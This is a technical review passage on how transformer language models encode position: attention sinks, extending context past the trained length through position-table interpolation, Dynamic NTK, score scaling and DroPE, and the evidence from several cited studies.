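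Some models rotate only part of each query and key, which makes the two influences easier to separate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) studied a head that helps predict closing brackets by attending to the matching opening bracket. The head has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. The matching bracket received the most attention in 17.6% of cases with all coordinates, 15.3% with only the unrotated ones, and 0.04% with only the rotated ones.

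Unrotated coordinates can still carry position from the residual stream, so these figures do not prove that the head relies on content. A second experiment replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key from the same position in another sequence, where the bracket was of a different type. Average attention to that position fell from 0.18 to 0.06. The position had not changed, so the fall must be due to content.

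### Attention sinks and decay with distance

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong and colleagues tested how position affects two common attention patterns: the attention sink at the start of the text and the decrease in attention scores with distance. They subtracted either the position means or the whole average vector at each position (the position mean plus $\mu$) from the queries and keys of their TinyLlama models, then recalculated the scores. In the models with rotary position encoding and those with no position encoding, the scores between the first tokens and the rest dropped sharply after either subtraction.

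A short calculation helps to interpret this result. Averaged over texts, the score before the softmax splits exactly into two parts (leaving out the constant $1/\sqrt{d_k}$):

$$\mathbb{E}[q_i\cdot k_j] = \bar q_i\cdot\bar k_j + \operatorname{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_i,k_j)$$

Once the first token's extreme activations have appeared, its vector is nearly the same in every text. Subtracting the average vectors leaves only the covariance, so the first token's key has little left that could vary with the query, and the attention sink must disappear. Subtracting only the position means also removes the first token's advantage, because it leaves that token with an average key.

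Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that the attention sink depends on a fixed vector at the first token. It doesn't show that this vector belongs to a graded position signal like GPT-2's coil. Because they only recalculated the scores, it also doesn't show what the model would do without the vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues found stronger causal evidence in GPT-2, where exchanging rewritten position signals nearly eliminated the sink.

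Sinks can also help a head write position into the stream. Adler and colleagues found that heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7 in GPT-2 attend most to the start marker, whose value vector is the same for every query. The heads' outputs still vary with position because the query contains the current token's position vector, which can change how much attention goes to the marker and so how much of that fixed value the head adds. Some other heads in the second layer copy position vectors from the tokens they attend to. GPT-2's position vectors explain 56 to 67% of the variance in these heads' outputs, compared with at most 13% in the layer's remaining heads.

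The decay of attention scores with distance also depended on the position component in TinyLlama. Without position encoding, the decay disappeared when Dong and colleagues removed either the position means or the whole average vectors. Nearby tokens tend to share a topic, so content could have preserved some decay, but this effect was evidently too weak to show. With rotary encoding, these removals made the scores flatter, which is more surprising because rotary encoding also supplies distance information. However, if Dong and colleagues averaged the queries and keys after the rotation, subtracting the averages would also remove the effect of rotary encoding.

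The paper's appendix reports that the sinks also disappear in Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B, Qwen1.5-7B and a TinyLlama-style model trained without position encoding from the start. Its account of decay is contradictory, because it says that "long-term decay is observed" after the removal and calls this consistent with TinyLlama, where the decay had faded. The word "not" may be missing, or rotary encoding may maintain the decay by itself in the three larger models.

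The evidence for these models is heat maps of the first 50 tokens, with no summary statistics, so it is unclear whether their decay depends on the position component. Fifty tokens is also a short span for measuring long-range decay, and Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position has most of its effect in about the first 25.

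## What happens past the trained context length

GPT-2's position table has 1,024 rows, so the model cannot process a 1,025th token unless someone supplies a position vector for it. Models without a table, such as Llama, can run on texts of any length, but their predictions usually break down soon after a text exceeds the trained context length. Unfamiliar position signals in the residual stream are one possible cause.

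### New position vectors for GPT-2

Suppose GPT-2 is given 2,048 tokens, twice its limit. The table shows the vector that position 1,501 would get under each of five ways of extending the position embeddings.

| Method | Vector for position 1,501 |
|---|---|
| Copy the last row | Row 1,023 |
| Repeat the table from the start | Row 477 |
| Give every two neighbouring tokens the same row | Row 750 |
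| Interpolate | Halfway between rows 750 and 751 |
| Continue the curve | A new point beyond row 1,023 |

Karypis, McAuley and Karypis (2023), in *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences*, tested interpolation. To extend the table by a whole factor $\beta$, they set the vector at position $i$ to

$$e'_i = \left(1-\frac{i \bmod \beta}{\beta}\right) e_{\lfloor i/\beta\rfloor} + \frac{i \bmod \beta}{\beta}\; e_{\lfloor i/\beta\rfloor+1}$$

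The last $\beta-1$ positions have no right-hand neighbour to interpolate towards, so they copy the final row.

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes a coil, which makes interpolating between its rows look promising. If the circle turns twice over 1,024 positions, a point halfway between two neighbouring rows lies inside the circle by only about 1/50,000 of the radius, so the new vectors are almost indistinguishable from familiar ones. However, each token now moves only half as far along the curve. In a head that gives each token three times the weight of the one before it, halving the slope of the scores would reduce that ratio to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, and a fivefold extension would reduce it to about 1.25.

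Karypis and colleagues first adapted each model to the style of scientific papers by training it for one pass over a collection of them at its original context length. They then measured perplexity on longer texts without further training.

| Length relative to training | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (interpolated table) | Pythia, 1.4 billion (rotary) | BLOOM (ALiBi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6.68 | 6.68 | 7.22 |
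| 2× | 6.33 | 17.35 | 7.30 |
| 3× | 6.39 | 45.80 | 7.65 |
| 4× | 7.10 | 69.29 | 7.77 |
| 5× | 8.44 | not reported | not reported |

The larger GPT-2 model still performs well with the stretched table. Its trained length is 1,024 tokens and the other two models' is 2,048, so the rows compare only relative lengths. GPT-2 small does less well. Its perplexity is 9.3 at both its original length and twice that length, but rises to 13.3 at four times. The larger model has the less distinct helix, so a clean helix can't be what makes interpolation work.

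The improvement from 6.68 to 6.33 doesn't show that GPT-2 uses text more than 1,024 tokens back. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a prediction has an average of about 512 earlier tokens to draw on. In a text of 2,048, the average is about 1,024, which helps even if the model ignores everything more than 1,024 tokens back. The test texts also differ, because Karypis and colleagues discarded papers shorter than the length they were testing. A fairer baseline would give every prediction the most recent 1,024 tokens.

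Most of GPT-2 small's performance drop at four times its trained context length seems to come from a lack of training with the new spacing between positions. Karypis and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1,024 tokens made of four segments from a longer text, each keeping its original position numbers. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from 13.3 to 8.0, close to the 7.8 they got by training on full-length texts.

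Copying the last position vector performs poorly because it gives every later token the same vector, which removes the distinctions between positions. Interpolation gives each position its own vector, and in the measurements on GPT-2 it does not perform poorly, at least up to three or four times the trained length. These measurements contradict *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025), which claims that both methods perform poorly because neither preserves the distinctions between positions.

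*LongEmbed* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared repeating, sharing and interpolating position vectors in two BERT-style models that turn a document into a single vector for search. There was no significant difference between the methods when the models were extended from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096. Cutting the document into 512-token pieces and averaging their vectors worked about as well. Search often depends on whether a certain fact appears anywhere in a document, so this task may be too easy to reveal damage to the position signal. Training only the added position vectors, with the rest of the model frozen, improved results further, by about 5 points for one of the two models.

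### Continuing the curve

Karypis and colleagues did not extend GPT-2's helix past its last row. Doing so would require fitting the curve to earlier rows, since row 1,023 lies off it. The circular part would then return to values that occurred in training, but the part along the axis would keep moving further outside the trained range.

The original transformer's fixed sinusoids allow a comparable test, because their formula gives a vector for any position. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a 16-layer model with sinusoids on 512-token sequences. Its perplexity improved for up to 20 extra tokens, stayed level until about 50 and then got worse. A version trained on 1,024 tokens improved for only about 50 extra tokens.

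The new vectors were not longer than the old ones, and every coordinate stayed between −1 and 1. But slightly more than half of the sine and cosine pairs take more than 512 tokens to complete a turn, so they reach new angles as soon as the text exceeds the trained length. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* instead attributes the failure to the ambiguity that arises when waves repeat after 10,000 positions, but that cannot explain a failure within 50 tokens.

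Press and colleagues compared models that differed only in their position method. Perplexity improved for 100 to 200 tokens past the trained length with rotary encoding, and for 600 to 800 with T5's learned distance scores. ALiBi did best at about twice the trained length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. The position method therefore has a large effect on how well a model handles longer texts, though these comparisons do not show what goes wrong inside the model.

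### Familiar vectors in unfamiliar places

A model can also struggle when every position vector is one it has trained on. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, gave models short inputs that started partway through the position table. With a shift of $k$, the vector for token $i$ becomes

$$x_i = e_i + p_{i+k}$$

The distances between the words stay the same. If the model used only these distances, the shift would make no difference.

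Shifting the token positions makes a large difference in GPT-2, where more than 70% of the test sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. GPT-2, OPT and BART all became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was largely unaffected. The test favoured the models, because Sinha and colleagues left the special token at the start of the input in its usual position after finding that moving it hurt performance.

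They also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six standard tasks. Performance usually dropped under a shift, and larger models were more sensitive. But some prompts worked best at a nonzero shift, so the effect is partly erratic.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the shifted vectors conflict with position information that models like GPT-2 get from the causal mask. A sentence starting at position 300 normally has 300 tokens before it. In the test it has almost none, so the position table and the mask imply different positions. RoBERTa's resilience fits this explanation, because it has no causal mask and so no second position signal.

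Interpolation produces a similar conflict. Token 2,000 receives a position vector from around row 1,000 but has 2,000 predecessors. GPT-2's modest losses on interpolated texts suggest that it can tolerate some mismatch between the row number and the number of predecessors when both still increase together.

### How the position means change in longer texts

Models without a position table don't need new position vectors for longer texts, so one can compare the position signal their layers produce on those texts with the signal from shorter ones. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* makes this comparison for the six TinyLlama variants, which Zican Dong and colleagues trained with a context length of 2,048 tokens and then ran on 8,192. For each position past 2,048, they computed the highest cosine similarity between its average vector (the position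 mean plus the global mean) and any average vector from the trained range.

Perplexity stayed stable in only two of the six variants, one with an 80-token window and no position encoding, and the other with a 512-token window and rotary encoding. In both, the average vectors stayed close to those within the trained context length. In the other four, the average vectors changed rapidly after position 2,048 and perplexity rose sharply.

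The design nearly guarantees the result for the 80-token window. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so information can travel at most about 22 × 80 = 1,760 tokens through the network. Vectors at later positions cannot depend on where the text began, and this was already true near the end of the training texts. Both the average vectors and the perplexity therefore have to stay stable, so their agreement in this variant is not evidence that one causes the other.

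The variant with a 512-token window and no encoding is more informative because every token after the 511th attends to exactly 512 tokens, as in training, and there are no rotation angles. Yet on a collection of books, its perplexity rises from 12.9 at 2,048 tokens to 714 at 4,096. The main thing that can still differ from training is a signal passed on from the start of the text, which can travel 22 × 512 = 11,264 tokens. The position means reflect such a signal, although it could also affect how widely the vectors spread.

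The model with rotary encoding and the same window could carry the signal just as far, but its average vectors stabilize. Rotary encoding already supplies the distances between tokens, so training may have made this model less likely to encode distance from the start.

The ALiBi variant failed, which is surprising because ALiBi worked well for Press and colleagues and in BLOOM. Dong and colleagues converted a rotary model to ALiBi partway through training, and the converted model may not have learned to use ALiBi as those earlier models did.

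Three more models were then tested at twice their trained length. The last columns show the tokens' average attention to the start of the text.

| Model | Trained length | Perplexity, trained length | Perplexity, twice that | Similarity of average vectors | Attention to start, within trained length | Attention to start, 1.5 to 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
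| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.6 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.056 |
| TinyLlama design, no encoding | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351.5 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.0006 |

In all three, the average vectors leave their usual range, the attention sink collapses and perplexity rises sharply. But the size of the shift doesn't predict how badly a model degrades. Yi-9B has the lowest similarity and the lowest final perplexity. The model without position encoding has by far the highest similarity and still breaks down.

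Dong and colleagues also passed the last layer's average vectors through the output layer to see which words the position signal alone would favour. In these three models, the scores had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the trained range. They take the change as a sign that unfamiliar position vectors distort predictions directly, but the change is small next to the rise in perplexity. The loss of the normal attention pattern seems a more likely cause of that rise.

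### How context extension stretches the position curve

Several methods let a trained model handle texts longer than those it was trained on, without further training. In rotary models, Dynamic NTK does this by slowing the rotations as the text grows, and it slows the slowest ones most. In models without position encoding, multiplying all attention scores by a constant $\lambda$ slightly above 1 works.

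To see how these methods change the position signal, Dong and colleagues matched each average vector in the extended model to the most similar one in the original. They then took the last position in the longer text whose best match was the end of the trained range, and divided it by the trained length. This effective ratio is 2 if a method stretches the original curve evenly over a text twice the trained length.

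| TinyLlama variant and method | Target length | Effective ratio | Similarity to original vectors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, Dynamic NTK | 2× | 2.05 | 0.99 | 6.00 |
| Rotary, Dynamic NTK | 4× | 3.75 | 0.96 | 6.78 |
| No encoding, scores × 1.2 | 2× | 2.56 | 0.98 | 8.95 |
| No encoding, scores × 1.3 | 4× | 4.30 | 0.94 | 17.87 |

With Dynamic NTK at twice the length, token 4,000 therefore has roughly the average vector that token 2,000 had before. Karypis and colleagues similarly stretched GPT-2's position-embedding table, but here the stretching is a side effect of changing the attention scores.

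A head that scores the first token $s$ and all others 0 gives the first token the weight $e^s/(e^s+t-1)$. If position information depends on this weight, larger scores stretch the curve. Multiplying the scores by $\lambda$ raises the weight, so that position $t$ now has the weight that an earlier position $t'$ used to have:

$$\frac{t-1}{t'-1} = e^{(\lambda-1)s}$$

The measured ratio of 2.56 for $\lambda = 1.2$ implies that $s$ is about 4.7. The formula then predicts a ratio of 4.1 for $\lambda = 1.3$, close to the measured 4.30. In this simple head, only the first token's score matters. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues measured similar ratios, 2.38 and 4.10, when they scaled only the scores between the initial tokens and the rest.

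These comparisons do not establish why dynamic NTK helps the model. It returns the average vectors to their usual range, but it also keeps the rotation angles closer to those seen in training, and either change might explain the improvement.

### Replacing the position means

Dong and colleagues then changed the average vectors directly, in the full-attention TinyLlama without position encoding. The procedure has four steps:

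1. Run the model on many texts and record the average vector $\bar h_t$ at each position after the fourth layer, both within the trained length and beyond it.
2. Take the averages for positions 5 to 2,048 and interpolate between them to get $r$ times as many vectors, $\hat h_5, \hat h_6, \dots$
3. Run the model on a new long text up to the fourth layer. At every token after the first four, subtract the old average and add the interpolated one, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

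$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \bar h_t + \alpha\,\hat h_t$$

4. Run the remaining layers as usual.

The first four tokens stay unchanged because the position signal of later tokens depends on them. Dong and colleagues chose the fourth layer by trying each layer on texts of 8,192 tokens.

The intervention was different for the variant with a 512-token window and no position encoding. It widened the window by a factor $r$, so that the signal from the start travels $r$ times as far in each layer, and scaled the scores slightly. The table gives perplexity on books.

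| Model and treatment | 2K tokens | 4K | 6K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, untreated | 11.92 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Scores × 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | 54.26 | over 1,000 |
| Averages replaced, $r=2$, $\alpha=1.1$ | 13.54 | 15.58 | not reported | not reported |
| Averages replaced, $r=5$, $\alpha=1.3$ | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |
| 512-token window, untreated | 12.86 | 713.5 | 660.3 | 660.5 |
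| Window doubled, scores × 1.1 | 13.70 | 14.10 | not reported | not reported |
| Window × 4, scores × 1.2 | 17.23 | 31.66 | 29.27 | 29.30 |

Replacing one vector per position, after one layer, lowers perplexity at 4,096 tokens from over 1,000 to 15.6. The replacement keeps the tokens' own content and doesn't change how many tokens each one can attend to. If the unfamiliar averages were only a by-product of the failure, replacing them should not help. This is the strongest evidence that the position component causes the breakdown in a model without position encoding. In the second such model, which Dong and colleagues trained from scratch, replacement also lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens, from 110.7 to 29.5. That is about the same as the model's perplexity of 29.0 at 2,048 tokens without replacement.

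It is less clear which part of the average vectors matters. They contain both the global mean and the position means, so the procedure might help by restoring a normal overall average, whether or not the positions are in the right order. Giving every token past 2,048 the same familiar vector would test this, but Dong and colleagues do not report trying it. The constant $\alpha$ also rescales both parts together. Dong and colleagues describe it as at least 1 but used 0.8 for the model trained from scratch.

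Later layers partly undo the replacement. With $r = 4$, the effective ratio shrinks from layer to layer and ends below 4. Those layers still attend to the first tokens of a text that really is four times as long, so they presumably add the unstretched signal back. Raising $\alpha$ slows the ratio's decline.

Replacement has little practical value. Cutting the text to its last 2,048 tokens would give the untreated model a perplexity of about 11.9, which is better than the repaired model's 15.6 with twice the context. Dong and colleagues measured only perplexity, so it is also unknown whether the repaired model can use anything from the distant part of the text.

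### Unseen rotation angles

Dong and colleagues did not try replacement on rotary models, and they acknowledge that unfamiliar rotary encodings play a crucial part in those models. With the usual rotary settings, 64 coordinates per head and a trained length of 2,048 tokens, 11 of the 32 coordinate pairs never complete a full turn during training, so at longer distances they reach angles that did not occur in training.

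This could explain the collapse of the attention sink without relying on any change in the position means. When Llama-3-8B reaches position 8,300, the only tokens at an unfamiliar distance are the hundred or so at the start of the text, which always include the first token. Attention to the first token would degrade first, and the altered attention outputs would then push the position means in later layers out of their usual range. The shift in the position means would be a result of the failure, or at most an intermediate step in it.

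Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mesa-Extrapolation*, provide some evidence for that order of events. They tracked the values of selected coordinates of the vectors inside Llama 2 7B Chat along the text. In the second layer, these values changed markedly with position. They took the value at the trained length, about 4,000 tokens, as a threshold and predicted that the model would fail once a coordinate crossed it.

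With Dynamic NTK, the coordinate crossed the threshold at about 12,000 tokens. With ReRoPE, which leaves rotary distances unchanged up to a limit $N$ and treats every larger distance as $N$, it did not cross. Both predictions matched the model's later performance. ReRoPE changes only the rotation angles, so its effect on the coordinate shows that these angles can control whether values in the residual stream stay within their usual range.

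The threshold itself is weaker evidence, because any coordinate that rises or falls steadily with position, like the position channels found in Mistral, will pass the value it had at the trained length as soon as the position exceeds that length. Ma and colleagues also selected which coordinates to display, and there were only two correct predictions.

They also prove that there are weights for which a value stays above a threshold within the trained length and falls below it beyond that length, both with a simple distance penalty and with no position encoding. When distances are capped at $N$, the same weights keep the value above the threshold in longer texts. The proofs assume that the model fails when the value crosses the threshold, and they use weights built for the purpose, so they show only that such a mechanism is possible.

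Keeping the rotation angles within the range seen in training can change how attention heads match content over long distances. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that extending a text by a factor $s$ without new angles requires slowing the slowest rotations to at most $1/s$ of their original speed. Heads that match content over long distances rely mainly on those slow rotations, while heads that attend to neighbouring tokens use the fast ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the extension method YaRN left the average attention pattern of a neighbour-attending head almost unchanged but considerably shifted the attention of a content-matching head.

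In tests at up to twice the trained length, YaRN kept perplexity steady, but the model could not retrieve facts from far back in the text. Its results closely matched those of a model that received only the last part of the text. Steady perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model, including the interpolated GPT-2, uses its longer context.

The argument about slow rotations applies to methods that change the speed of rotation. Other methods reuse distances that occurred in training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes one of these, SelfExtend, which keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and puts distant ones into groups that share a distance. This also avoids new angles, but it blurs the order of distant tokens.

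### Attention outputs that vary less

Longer texts could also cause problems unrelated to position encoding. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) argue in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that attention outputs become too uniform when a head averages over more tokens than it did in training. They fed random tokens to Llama-3.2-1B with its position encoding switched off. The standard deviation of one coordinate of the first layer's attention output fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the length $N$, so the variance followed the $1/t$ law. The standard deviation also fell clearly with ordinary sentences and normal position encoding.

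To isolate the effect of length, Li and colleagues trained one-layer models on tasks in which order doesn't matter, such as finding the item with the largest value. The training sequences had at most 16 items. Accuracy on the largest-value task was 99.6% at 16 items, 99.2% at 32, 62.5% at 2,048 and 20.8% at 16,384. The models had no position encoding, so length alone can cause failure.

Normalising the attention outputs, which restores much of their overall spread, raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.9% at 2,048 items and from 20.8% to 22.6% at 16,384. The gains were consistent over 100 training runs, but most of the lost accuracy did not return. Shrinking variance therefore accounts for only part of the drop, even in this simple setting. Attention also spreads more thinly as the number of items grows, so the right item receives less weight.

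Both effects are too gradual to explain the sudden failures of language models. Doubling the length reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, and the one-layer model lost less than half a percentage point when its input doubled from 16 items to 32. But doubling the length raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6.74 to over 1,000. The variance also shrinks on ordinary sentences of lengths that Llama-3.2-1B handles well, so a model can adapt to the shrinkage in training.

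### Dropping rotary encoding after training

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, trains a model with rotary encoding, then removes the encoding and continues training briefly at the original length. In a model with about half a billion parameters, they removed it for the last 2 billion of 16 billion training tokens. The final perplexity was 21.73, compared with 21.72 for rotary encoding throughout and 23.77 for no encoding at any stage.

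They applied the same treatment to SmolLM, a small model with rotary position embeddings and a trained context length of 2,048 tokens, and tested whether it could find a number hidden in a long text. The table shows the success rates.

| Method | 2× trained length | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling (fixed factor) | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

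On three long-text tasks with Llama 2 7B, DroPE scored 26.1 on average, against 20.0 for the unmodified model and 21.9 for the best rescaling method. The large gains in retrieval suggest that rotation angles are a major obstacle in rotary models. The comparison is somewhat confounded because DroPE also involves further training (at least 30 billion tokens for SmolLM), while the rescaling methods involve none.

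Removing the angles does not remove the position signal, since the causal mask still produces one. Dong and colleagues' models without position encoding broke down for exactly that reason, and multiplying the attention scores by a constant helped them. DroPE uses the same remedy on longer texts. Gelberg and colleagues chose the constant that gave the lowest perplexity at the target length. For the model they trained from scratch and an extension factor $s$, the best value was

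$$\lambda = 1 + 0.412\,\ln s$$

At twice the trained length this gives 1.29, close to the 1.2 that Dong and colleagues used. SmolLM needed a much smaller coefficient, 0.103 instead of 0.412, which gives 1.07 at twice the trained length.

The constant might work by stretching the position curve back over familiar values, or by concentrating attention that would otherwise spread too thinly. Measuring the position means of a DroPE model with and without the constant would help distinguish these explanations.
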